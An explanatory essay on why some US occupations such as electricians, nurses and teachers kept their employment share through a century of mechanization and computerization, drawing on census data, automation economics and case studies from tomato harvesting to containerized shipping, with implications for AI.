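# Why some occupations resisted a century of technology, and what that implies for AI

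## What does it mean for an occupation to resist technology?

An occupation is usually said to resist technology when employers and households keep hiring people for it over a long period while machines take over other work. Examples include plumbers, electricians, nurses' aides, schoolteachers and hairdressers. Farming is the usual contrast. More than 40 percent of American workers were farmers or farm labourers in 1880, but only about 3 percent were in 1970. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) calculated those shares from census records in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, and note that farm output kept rising as farm employment fell. This was mechanization, in which powered machines replaced muscle. Computerization later replaced routine clerical and control work. The share of American jobs held by secretaries, billing clerks and similar office staff has fallen by more than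 half since 1990.

Artificial intelligence and robotics raise the question of whether the occupations that survived both waves would survive another. Their record helps answer it only if it is clear why they survived, and the number of workers in an occupation can hold steady for quite different reasons.

### A job is a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation mostly start from the task, a single piece of work within a job, such as bending a pipe or dressing a patient. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do, lists 18,796 tasks across 1,016 occupations, or about 18.5 each (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*). Automation happens when a machine does a task that people used to do.

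*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps: define the business question, find the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present it. An AI system finds the data and runs the analysis unchecked, then drafts the report, which the data scientist checks. The data scientist still defines the question and presents the report without AI. Three of the five steps have changed, but the firm still employs a data scientist.

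Automating some of an occupation's tasks therefore rarely eliminates the occupation. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010. Many had disappeared, but Bessen attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because demand for boardinghouses fell, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Survival alone, however, doesn't show that an occupation resisted technology. Agriculture still employs a little under 2 percent of American workers, but farm work did not resist the tractor. The occupations that need explaining are those that kept roughly their former share of the workforce.

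Whether a partly automated occupation shrinks depends a good deal on how many of its tasks machines take over. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) compared the wording of patents with descriptions of what each American occupation did, decade by decade from 1850 to 2010, and related the results to census employment. Occupations whose tasks were, on average, more similar to the new inventions later had slower employment growth. Among occupations with the same average similarity, employment grew faster in those where the inventions affected only a few tasks, because workers could spend their time on the others. The automatic telephone exchange took over nearly everything an operator did, whereas software that files an economist's expense claims leaves the economist more time for economics. Patents record only inventions, however, and Liu and colleagues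 could not observe which firms installed the machines.

The tasks in a bundle may also be hard to separate. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu) argues that because employers pay for jobs rather than tasks, the effect of AI depends on what it costs to split a task off. Radiology is the standard example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that machines would displace radiologists, but the specialty is now among the best paid in medicine and is hiring at record levels, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide the hard cases. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) concludes that indices adding up the automation risk of separate tasks overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another.

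The tasks that make up an occupation also change. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat automation and the creation of new tasks for people as opposing forces, since automation displaces labour and new tasks bring it back. An occupation can keep its name for a century while much of its work is replaced.

### When a firm uses the machine

A machine that can do a task still has to do it for less money. The usual rule is that a firm uses a machine when its cost per unit of the task is below the wage cost per unit. In the notation of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), that is

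$$\frac{R}{A_K} < W$$

where $R$ is the cost of using the machine for, say, an hour, $A_K$ is the number of units it completes in that hour, and $W$ is what the firm pays in wages for one unit. The saving, as a fraction of the wage cost, is $1 - R/(A_K W)$.

Suppose an electrician costs 40 dollars an hour and bends 20 lengths of pipe an hour, so $W$ is 2 dollars per length. A bending machine costs 30 dollars an hour but bends only 10 lengths, or 3 dollars each. The firm keeps the electrician on the task, although the machine is cheaper by the hour. A better machine that also costs 30 dollars an hour but bends 30 lengths would lower the cost to 1 dollar each, half what the firm pays with the electrician. If electricians' pay rose to 70 dollars an hour, each hand-bent length would cost 3.50 dollars, and even the old machine would be cheaper.

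Whether a machine replaces a worker depends on its cost as well as its speed. Susskind observes in *What Will Remain for People to Do* that some robots fold laundry more productively than people do, but cost so much that hiring a cleaner still makes sense. $R$ and $W$ are also market prices, so they adjust. Even if machines outdid people at every task, Susskind argues, it would be wasteful to leave people idle, so they could still find work where their disadvantage was smallest. He adds that this reasoning does not guarantee a living wage.

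Much of a machine's cost comes before it does any work, so whether it pays for itself depends partly on the size of the customer. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. If the system cost $60,000 a year (an invented figure), a bakery would need 21 bakers to break even. Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even point the minimum viable scale. A plumber with one van also falls below it, unless a supplier can spread the development cost over thousands of plumbers.

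Accuracy also costs money. The later study by Li and colleagues finds that the price of an AI system climbs steeply as its error rate approaches zero, so a firm often does best to automate part of a task and pay people to do the rest. They estimate that a firm building its own systems would find it worthwhile to automate only work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for tasks computer vision could do. The figure covers only image-reading software, and it rises sharply when many firms share one system.

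The rule can also mislead because it treats each task separately. Demirer and colleagues show that when AI performs several consecutive steps, one human check at the end can cover them all. It may then be cheaper to have AI do a neighbouring step too, even where a person would be the better choice for that step alone. Conversely, a job whose AI-friendly steps are scattered among the others is automated less than the number of those steps would suggest.

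### Could not, did not, and demand grew

Take an invented trade, stove fitting, in a town of old houses. Fitters do three things:

- They bring the flue out through the roof. No two roofs are alike, and no machine can do it.
- They test the finished stove for leaks. A sensor could do this perfectly well, but a bylaw demands a licensed fitter's signature, and customers like to see somebody check.
- They used to cut and weld the flue pipe by hand. A factory now does that, and the time to fit a stove has dropped from ten hours to six.

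Stoves became cheaper as a result, and yearly orders rose from 100 to 200. Total fitting work went up from 1,000 hours to 1,200.

Machines *could not* do the roof, *did not* do the leak test, and took over the pipe-cutting entirely, but *demand grew* fast enough to replace the lost hours. If orders had risen only to 120, the same factory would have cut the work to 720 hours. Someone who looked only at employment would miss these differences and conclude that technology had not affected the trade.

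For years economists explained what machines could not do by separating routine tasks from non-routine ones. Routine tasks follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down, while non-routine tasks depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully put into words. Susskind argues that machines have crossed this boundary and others like it, and he prefers to assume that they will keep taking on more tasks, gradually and unpredictably. His argument is a good reason not to rely on the distinction for forecasts, but it doesn't settle how well the distinction explains the twentieth century.

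The telephone exchange is the best-documented case of firms not using a machine that already existed. Automatic call switching was invented in 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business and came to employ more people than any other US company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) rule out several easy explanations, because AT&T had capital, expertise and its own equipment factory. They attribute the delay to two obstacles. Switching was tied to almost every other activity in the company, from billing to customer relations, so those had to change with it. The machines were also profitable only in large exchanges, and much of the country lived in places with small ones.

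Customers can also delay the adoption of a technology. Automatic elevators dated from 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in them, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, which relies on an NPR report. This evidence is thin, though it fits the late disappearance of elevator operators.

Rising demand can keep an occupation growing even as machines take over much of its work. During the nineteenth century, machines removed 98 percent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers increased because cloth became cheaper and people bought much more of it. Bessen found something similar among American bank tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers was still growing when he wrote in 2016. This requires elastic demand, meaning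 that a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity sold by more than 1 percent. Demand may not stay elastic. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* follows American textiles, steel and cars over two centuries and finds that productivity gains first added jobs, then removed them once buyers had about as much as they wanted.

### Shares, productivity and substitution

An occupation's employment can be measured as a level, the number of people in it, or as a share, its percentage of all workers. The two can move in opposite directions. If an occupation grows from 1 million people in a workforce of 50 million to 1.5 million in a workforce of 150 million, its level rises by half a million while its share halves from 2 percent to 1 percent. Deming and colleagues prefer shares for long comparisons because the workforce changes in size and composition. A share is the better measure of whether an occupation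 kept pace with the rest of the workforce.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker. It ties employment to output through a simple identity:

$$\text{hours worked} = \frac{\text{output}}{\text{output per hour}}$$

The stove fitters' productivity rose by two-thirds, from one stove in ten hours to one in six, and their output doubled, so their hours grew by a fifth. Because hours equal output divided by productivity, an occupation's hours can hold steady in two ways. Either productivity hardly changes, or it rises and output keeps pace. In the first case, if wages keep up with those in industries where productivity grows faster, the work becomes steadily more expensive, which economists call the Baumol effect.

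The last concept concerns how far plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, is the percentage by which buyers shift the ratio of two goods when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose finished kitchens, $Y$, require cabinets, $X_1$, and fitting work, $X_2$, with equal weights:

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12 X_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

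One unit each of cabinets and fitting gives one unit of $Y$. Suppose a factory then makes 100 units of cabinets while fitting stays at 1. If $\sigma$ is 2, output rises to about 30 and would keep rising without limit as cabinets increased. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, output rises to 1.98, and even an infinite supply of cabinets would not raise it above 2. When the elasticity is below one, each input limits total output. Jones and Tonetti base their model of automation and growth on that assumption and call the limiting tasks weak links.

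### The candidate barriers

A barrier is anything that keeps a task from being automated. The most obvious candidate is physical variability. The place, objects and steps can differ so much between jobs that a machine built for one basement fails in another. Tacit knowledge may have kept out machines that needed explicit instructions. Construction is spread over many firms and one-off sites, so nobody may repeat a task often enough to recover the price of a machine. Licences and work rules can reserve a task for a qualified person even if a machine could do it. Liability gives a firm reason to keep a human in charge where a mistake could burn down a house or injure a patient. Customers may prefer a person, as audiences still prefer human chess players to the programs that beat them. Cost is a barrier when wages are too low or the customer is too small to justify buying a machine. Rising demand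 also keeps people employed, but it isn't a barrier because it doesn't keep machines out.

The distinction matters for AI because technical barriers may fall as machines improve, but barriers of law or preference may remain even when a machine can do the task as well as a trained person and costs no more.

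## How stable were these occupations over the past century?

Not all of these occupations kept their share of American employment between 1910 and 2000. Total employment grew from 39.2 million to 129.7 million, so an occupation had to more than triple in size to keep its share. The number of construction workers rose only from 1.7 million to 3.8 million, so their share fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent. Healthcare workers' share rose almost sixfold.

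The table compares occupations usually considered resistant to technology with some that shrank. The figures come from the decennial census. Each twentieth-century census classified occupations differently, so researchers recoded the responses using the 1950 list of occupations.

| Occupation | Share of employment, 1910 (%) | Share of employment, 2000 (%) | Workers, 1910 (millions) | Workers, 2000 (millions) |
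|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | 1.2 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 9.1 |
| Mechanics and repairers | 0.32 | 3.58 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Building cleaners and caretakers | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Teachers below college level | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| Personal care and service workers | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Electricians | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| All construction workers, including electricians | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
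| Labourers outside farms and mines | 10.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Private household workers | 6.0 | 0.45 (1990) | 2.3 | 0.5 (1990) |
| Mine operatives and labourers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Farmers and farm managers | 15.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Farm labourers and foremen | 17.4 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The occupations in the last five rows accounted for just over half of American workers in 1910 and about one in twenty by the end of the century. Even the decline in construction workers looks mild by comparison.

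### Behind the shares

Carpenters account for most of the building trades' relative decline. Electricians gained, but mostly between 1910 and 1920. For the next eighty years they did little more than keep pace with the workforce.

Barbers, beauticians and manicurists also held a nearly constant share of workers, as did dentists and pharmacists. Clergy slipped from 0.32 to 0.29 percent. Bartenders went from 0.29 to 0.24 percent, dipping to 0.06 in 1920, when Prohibition began. A flat share doesn't always mean flat demand. Physicians made up 0.40 percent of workers in 1910 and 0.36 percent in 1970, partly because medical schools restricted enrolment, and then rose to 0.55 percent by 2000 as new schools opened and more foreign-trained doctors arrived. Lawyers and judges followed a similar path, from 0.29 percent in 1910 to 0.35 in 1970 and 0.71 in 2000.

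Mechanics and repairers are an odd example of resistance to technology, because their jobs existed thanks to machines. Their share rose to a peak of 3.91 percent in 1960 as Americans filled factories, farms and homes with equipment that needed repair, then fell slightly as the equipment became more reliable.

Teaching grew for a reason that the employment figures alone conceal. American schools had about 35 pupils per teacher in 1910 and 16.4 in 2000, while enrolment rose from 19.4 million to 53.0 million. At the 1910 ratio, schools in 2000 would have needed about 1.5 million teachers instead of 3.2 million. That would have been 1.2 percent of the workforce, less than the 1.4 percent that the same calculation gives for 1910. On these numbers, schoolteachers gained share only because schools chose to use more of them per pupil. (The table's total is higher because it also includes people who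 teach adults.)

Healthcare occupations grew at every skill level. Professional nurses rose from 0.3 to 2.1 percent of workers. Attendants in hospitals, nursing homes and doctors' and dentists' offices rose from 0.1 percent in 1920 to 2.2 percent in 2000, taking over routine duties from nurses and physicians.

### What has happened since 2000

The recoded series ends in 2000, and the nearest current figures mostly count workers by industry, so they include managers and office staff as well as tradespeople. Of the 163.5 million people at work in the United States in 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 12.1 million in construction (7.4 percent), 2.2 million in agriculture (1.4 percent) and 0.5 million in mining (0.3 percent). The construction share is higher than the 3.0 percent in the table because it covers everyone on a builder's payroll, so it does not show a rebound. The comparison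 is closer for farmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* implies that about 811,000 people, or 0.5 percent of the total, were working as farmers, ranchers or other agricultural managers.

Construction employment has recently grown faster than employment overall. The industry added about 2 million jobs between 2014 and 2024, a rise of 33 percent, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026). Total employment rose by 14.5 percent between 2013 and 2023. Some of construction's growth was a rebound, however, because the industry was still recovering from the housing crash in 2014. Employment in individual trades can also change sharply within a few years. The number of carpenters employed full time fell from 942,000 in 2023 to 757,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Federal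 Reserve's database. Some of that drop may be sampling error, and a change between any two years is weak evidence of a long-run trend.

Low-paid services have added fewer jobs than their reputation suggests. Deming and colleagues track five groups from 1980: health support (which includes home aides), protective services, food service, cleaning, and personal care (which includes barbers, fitness instructors and childcare workers). Employment in these services grew rapidly during the 1990s and 2000s, and economists came to see them as the refuge for workers who had lost factory jobs. Growth stopped in all five groups in the early 2010s. The pandemic then reduced employment in food service and personal care, which had only partly recovered by 2024. Health support is the only group that now clearly employs more people than it did twenty years ago, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects services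 for elderly and disabled people to add more jobs by 2035 than any other detailed industry.

Deming and colleagues attribute the stall to rising wages at the bottom of the labour market, not to machines. Higher wages made these workers more expensive to hire, and could later make it worthwhile to automate their work, as with self-service checkouts.

### How much the rest of the labour market changed

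Whether a steady share is remarkable depends on how much other occupations were moving. Deming and colleagues measure this with an index they call churn. They sort jobs into 20 broad groups, calculate how far each group's share of employment moved over a decade, ignore whether it rose or fell, and add up the results:

$$C_t=\sum_{i=1}^{20}\left|s_{i,t+10}-s_{i,t}\right|$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is group $i$'s share in year $t$. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent. These changes add 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to the index. Because the index counts both losses and gains, moving 1 percent of all jobs from farms to factories produces 2 points of churn.

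By this measure, occupations changed most between 1940 and 1970. Farming lost more than 13 percentage points of employment share, and transport's share fell from 15 to 8 percent as Americans switched from railways to cars. Occupations also changed more from 1880 to 1900 than in any decade of the computer age, but that figure covers two decades because the 1890 census records were lost.

Construction, installation and repair jobs grew rapidly between 1940 and 1970, even though the building trades were in long decline. This is partly because the category includes mechanics, whose share was still rising. The 1940 starting date probably matters too, because craft employment had not yet recovered from the Depression.

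Occupations' shares of employment changed least between 1990 and 2017. This weakens the common argument that an occupation such as electrician or hairdresser resisted technology if its share held steady while personal computers and the internet spread. Most other occupations' shares also held steady in those years, so a steady share needs no special explanation. A steady share between 1940 and 1970 is better evidence of resistance because shares were changing more then.

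This period of stability may be over. Churn between 2010 and 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and slightly higher again when Deming and colleagues extended the count to 2024. But those windows are twelve and fourteen years long, so they would show more change than a decade even if the pace hadn't changed, and they include the pandemic. The index also doesn't count movement within a group. If carpenters lost 100,000 jobs and electricians gained 100,000, measured churn would be zero.

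### Which occupations technology helped and hurt

Churn measures change without identifying its cause. Liu and colleagues try to isolate the part caused by technology by matching patents to job descriptions. The US government published no systematic descriptions of occupations before 1939, so the researchers had a language model search the web and list about 14 tasks for every census occupation in each decade from 1850. They count a task as exposed to an invention if the two descriptions are more alike than 95 percent of such pairs. The lists resemble the official descriptions for 1940, 1980 and 2010, but those for earlier decades can't be checked this way.

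Inventors may also target occupations where workers are already scarce, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the inventions they could predict from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, and the results hardly changed.

An occupation whose exposure was one standard deviation above average grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over the following decade. The effect is sizeable, but growth rates varied so widely (standard deviation of about 75 points) that exposure explains only a small part of the differences. The link is close to zero between 1880 and 1920, when the census categories were least consistent, so most of the conclusions rest on the period after 1910.

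The type of task made a large difference:

- **Manual tasks.** Occupations whose manual tasks resembled new inventions lost ground throughout the century.
- **Cognitive tasks.** Before the 1960s, inventions related to cognitive tasks went with faster job growth. A calculating machine made an accountant more useful. From the 1960s the relationship reversed, as software began to do some of the work itself.
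- **Interpersonal tasks.** Few inventions resembled these tasks at any time, and exposure had no clear effect on employment.

Technology therefore favoured occupations whose workers were more educated, better paid and more often female. Between 1910 and 2020, employment in the most educated fifth of occupations grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in the least educated fifth, and Liu and colleagues attribute about a third of that gap to technology. Employment in low-paid services also grew 1.7 points a year faster than in factory, transport and construction jobs, and technology accounts for about half of that difference. Economists use the term job polarization for growth at the top and bottom of the pay scale at the expense of the middle. Deming and colleagues note that it has occurred in many advanced economies in recent decades, though the century-long figures here cover only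 the United States.

Construction's share fell between 1910 and 2020 by about as much as Liu and colleagues predict from patents. This suggests that technology took some work from the building trades, though far less than it took from miners or farm hands.

Liu and colleagues predict that AI will reverse this pattern. Earlier machines mostly replaced manual work, but they expect AI to replace cognitive work, which is concentrated in educated and well-paid occupations. They assume that AI can do any cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn, that it affects tasks needing one to five years of preparation half as strongly, and that it gets cheaper by 14 percent a year, as computers did between 1984 and 2015. Under these assumptions, demand for the most educated occupations falls by 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated over a decade. Relative to factory, transport and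 construction workers, demand falls by 0.59 percent a year for managers and 0.85 percent for clerks and technicians. The education effect nearly doubles when they use another research team's ratings of what language models can do.

The reversal depends heavily on the assumption that AI does no manual work. A robot that could wire a house, for example, would change the forecast for electricians. The model's cut-off at five years of preparation is also a modelling choice, not a measured limit of AI. The forecast concerns relative demand, so construction workers could become more numerous relative to managers even if both groups shrank. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out any new tasks AI may create.

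### What job titles conceal

Drivers kept their title while their work changed almost completely. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of registered trucks rose from 10,000 to 1.1 million, and the horse driver's trade was disappearing. The 1910 census did not clearly separate drivers of horse-drawn vehicles from drivers of motor vehicles, and as a single category, road vehicle operators look like a fairly durable occupation. Their share of workers fell from 1.9 percent in 1910 to 1.5 percent in 1920, rose to 3.6 percent in 1960 and then settled at about 3 percent.

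Broad categories cause a similar problem. The number of labourers outside farms and mines changed little over ninety years, but the category includes gardeners and groundskeepers, whose numbers rose from 100,000 to 903,000. Without them, the total was 3.9 million in both 1910 and 2000.

Some of the growth in service jobs came from work that people had previously done without pay. In 1910 families provided most healthcare at home, and volunteers fought many fires. Households later began paying others to cook their meals, mind their children and mow their lawns. The census counts a home aide as employed, but not a daughter who does the same tasks for her mother, so the growth in care jobs overstates how much the amount of care grew.

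Domestic service shows the same problem in reverse. Its share fell by more than 90 percent, but some of the work moved to restaurants, laundries and day-care centres, where the census counted it under other headings. By 2000 the census no longer distinguished private household workers from other cleaners, cooks and child minders, so the table's figures for domestic service stop at 1990.

The census data also have smaller flaws. Census takers counted workers in April in 1910 but in January in 1920, when farms employed fewer seasonal hands, and the 1910 count may have included too many children as farm labourers. The construction and repair figures leave out foremen, whom the census grouped together across industries. These errors are too small to explain the collapse of farm work or the rise of nursing, but they could account for some of the change in an occupation such as the clergy, whose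 share moved by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

"Stable" therefore covers at least three different histories: carpenters slowly declined as a share of employment, barbers and (after 1920) electricians kept flat shares, and nursing and teaching grew rapidly. One explanation probably doesn't fit all three. The variety of electricians' workplaces might explain why machines took over so few of their tasks, but it cannot explain why healthcare's share of employment grew almost sixfold. Varied work was also not enough to protect an occupation, since servants cooked, cleaned and minded children in millions of different homes and their occupation still nearly disappeared.

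## Was the work too varied for machines?

Many economists would answer yes. A plumber's work differs from one house to the next, and for most of the twentieth century machines could only repeat what somebody had set them up to do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used this observation to distinguish routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, from non-routine ones. This distinction shaped most later work on automation. Sorting parts and repetitive assembly are routine manual tasks. Cleaning an office and driving a truck are non-routine manual tasks, and the three economists expected computers to have little effect on these.

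They took the reason from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Nobody learns to drive by studying the theory of the car. An electrician pulling cable through a wall can feel it snag and work it loose, but could not say exactly how hard to pull or when to twist. Apprentices could pick up this tacit knowledge by watching and trying, but programmers couldn't put it into a computer because they had to spell out every step.

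Physical skill was especially hard to spell out. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers whose reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen. But the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Moravec (1991) offered an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and are extremely good at it, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it badly and machines can easily beat them. Moravec estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perceiving and moving. Researchers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox.

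The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, that nobody has ever tested the paradox. AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, so the paradox looks true whether or not it holds across all tasks. Computer vision was a favourite example of a hard problem until it improved abruptly around 2012. Narayanan's objection is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict which tasks will stay hard. It matters less for the twentieth century, because the claim that robots of that period could not cope with an unfamiliar room doesn't depend on a survey of all possible tasks.

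A bigger difficulty for the theory is that varied manual work as a whole lost ground. Autor and his co-authors scored American employment from 1960 to 1998 using the Department of Labor's ratings of what each occupation required. Every type of task starts at 50 in 1960, and a lower score later means that employment had moved away from occupations that relied on it. Routine office work fell from 53 in 1970 to 44 in 1998, as they expected. But non-routine manual work fell to 41 by 1998, while routine manual work ended at 49. The fall in non-routine manual work was fastest in the 1960s, before computers had spread, and about three-quarters of that decade's fall came from employment shifting between industries. The measure is crude, since it consists of a single rating for coordination of eye, hand and foot, but it still shows that whatever protected plumbers did not protect everyone who did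 varied manual work.

### What variety costs

Variety seldom makes automation impossible, but it does make it expensive. Before a factory robot does anything useful, engineers have to build a fixture to hold the part, program the arm's path and test it. The firm pays for this once and spreads the cost over every identical repetition. The machine is worth using if

$$\frac{S}{n}+c<W$$

where $S$ is the setup cost, $n$ is the number of repetitions before the job changes, $c$ is the running cost of each repetition and $W$ is what the firm would pay in wages for each. The firm breaks even when $n = S/(W-c)$.

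Suppose a car factory spends $200,000 setting up a robot that makes a million identical welds, at a running cost of 5 cents each. Setup adds 20 cents per weld, for a total of 25 cents. If a human welder costs $1 per weld, the robot saves three-quarters of the cost and pays for itself after about 211,000 welds.

Now suppose a pipe has corroded in the crawl space under a ninety-year-old house. A plumber charges $120 for two hours' work. Somebody offers a robot that could do the repair for $20 in running costs, but first a technician must survey the space, clear a route around the ducts and program the job, which costs $800. The repair now costs $820. The robot would break even only if the same pipe in the same crawl space needed mending eight times. (All these figures are invented.)

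This differs from the problem of the small bakery that could not justify a camera system. A national plumbing company that handled a million repairs a year would be large enough to buy robots, but if each repair needs its own setup, $n$ is still 1 and the company would have no use for them.

The same task can be automated in one setting and done by hand in another. Autor (2014) points out in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that robots install windshields in car factories, while repair companies send technicians to replace broken ones. On the assembly line every frame is clean, identical and in the same place. A technician has to remove the broken glass and prepare a frame that may be bent or rusty.

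Engineers can therefore automate varied work without building a more adaptable machine if they can make the jobs more alike. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, noted in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Cars, for example, work poorly on rough ground, so governments paved many roads. Autor also describes the warehouse robots of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. The robots carried uniform shelves across a level floor to human workers, who still picked out the goods because no robot could handle such varied objects.

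### Varied work that shrank anyway

Variety alone did not protect jobs. Farm workers, dockers, miners and servants all worked with irregular objects or in irregular places, yet their occupations shrank.

Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, helped mechanise tomato picking by changing the tomato. The job looks no easier to mechanise than fixing a pipe. Fruit on a single vine ripened at different times, so Californian growers sent crews through the same field repeatedly, and ripe tomatoes bruise easily. *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010) describes how Hanna selected vines whose fruit set at about the same time, so that a machine could take the whole crop in one pass, and fruit firm enough to survive the handling. From 1949 the university's engineers designed a harvester alongside the new plant. They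 had a working machine in 1959, after many failed attempts, according to UC Davis' *Remaking Tomatoes for Robotic Harvesters*. The variety became known as the "square tomato" because its blocky shape kept it from rolling off.

Growers changed the fields as well. De la Peña (2013) recounts how tomato growing moved from small fields around Sacramento and Davis to the Fresno area, which had the flat land and steady irrigation that the harvester needed. The machine eventually cost $200,000, so growers also needed large plantings to justify buying one.

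The tomato harvester took about twenty years to develop, but growers adopted it in less than ten. Machines picked half of one percent of California's crop in 1961, 20 percent in 1965, 70 percent in 1966 and 99.9 percent by 1970, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021). The jump came after the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican farmworkers to the United States for the season, ended in 1964. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, studied the exclusion of almost half a million of these workers and could detect no effect on American farm wages or employment. They conclude that farms adopted machinery that needed less labour or switched to other crops. A working harvester had been on sale for several years by 1964, but growers had little reason to buy it while pickers were plentiful.

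The first harvesters cut labour by only about half. In 1965 an acre took 113 hours of work by hand and 61 by machine, because machines could not yet distinguish colours and more than a dozen people rode on each harvester to sort the fruit. Electronic sorters later took over much of that work. Miyao and Hartsough report that a harvester now averages 25 tons an hour with two to four sorters. A crew of thirty needed a full day to pick 75 tons by hand.

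The effect on total employment is harder to establish. Hartsough, an agricultural engineer at Davis, has argued that cheaper harvesting led to a larger crop, which created more jobs in fieldwork, transport and canning than the machine removed. The displaced pickers did not necessarily get those jobs. Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated the gross social return on the research at around 1,000 percent, and noted that the pickers received no compensation. A return that high fits the setup formula, since breeding a new tomato was slow and costly, but growers could then use it for the entire crop.

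Cotton bolls also open at different times, and they grow among leaves and stalks that can clog a machine or stain the fibre. An inventor patented a mechanical picker in 1850, and one patented in 1933 could do the work of at least 50 people, but manufacturers did not produce pickers commercially in quantity until after the Second World War. Growers then planted varieties that ripened more evenly, sprayed the fields to strip the leaves and laid out rows to suit the machine, while gin operators added equipment to clean the dirtier harvest. By about 1970 machines picked nearly all American cotton.

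The machine was only partly responsible for the pickers' disappearance. Many Black and white families had already left the rural South for better-paid industrial jobs in the North, which gave landowners a reason to mechanise. For both cotton and tomatoes, engineers and breeders reduced $S/n$, but growers bought the machines in large numbers when labour became scarce.

A cargo ship of the early 1950s might carry almost 200,000 separate items, including sacks, barrels, crates and loose timber. Gangs of dockers fitted them into the hold by hand, and no two loads were alike. Containers put these goods into boxes of the same shape. The American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent his first container ship from Newark to Houston in 1956. International standards for the boxes followed in the 1960s, and by the 1980s containers carried most general cargo on the main routes. A crane driver could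 lift in one movement cargo that a gang would have spent hours stowing. Britain had more than 50,000 registered dockers in the mid-1960s and about 9,400 in 1989.

People still had to pack the containers, but that work moved inland to factories and warehouses, where they went on lifting awkward objects by hand. The container eliminated the need to handle those objects again at the port. A job made up of varied tasks can shrink when someone reorganises the work so that people do those tasks once instead of three times.

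**Mining.** Coal seams differ in thickness, slope and depth, and a miner in 1910 might cut, blast and shovel coal in a space too low to stand up in. Mining companies could not change the seams, but they could choose which ones to work and how to lay out the mine. Underground, they cut long rectangular panels of coal so that a machine could travel back and forth along a straight face under moving roof supports. Where the coal lay near the surface, they stripped away the rock above it, which turned a cramped underground job into earthmoving in the open. Much of the industry eventually moved from Appalachia to Wyoming, where the seams are thick and close to the surface. The change took most of the century. American coal employment fell by roughly nine-tenths between the early 1920s and 2000, while output rose by more than half.

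Competition from oil and gas also held down demand for miners, but it can't explain a fall of that size when output was growing.

**Domestic service.** Servants' work was at least as varied as any of these jobs, and it took place in other people's houses, which nobody could fully standardise. Utilities and manufacturers standardised parts of the work. Piped water came out of the same sort of tap in every home, so nobody had to carry buckets, and gas or electric heating meant nobody had to carry coal and ash. Washing machines worked because householders put their clothes into identical drums. These changes took decades too, and in 1940 nearly half of American homes still lacked complete plumbing.

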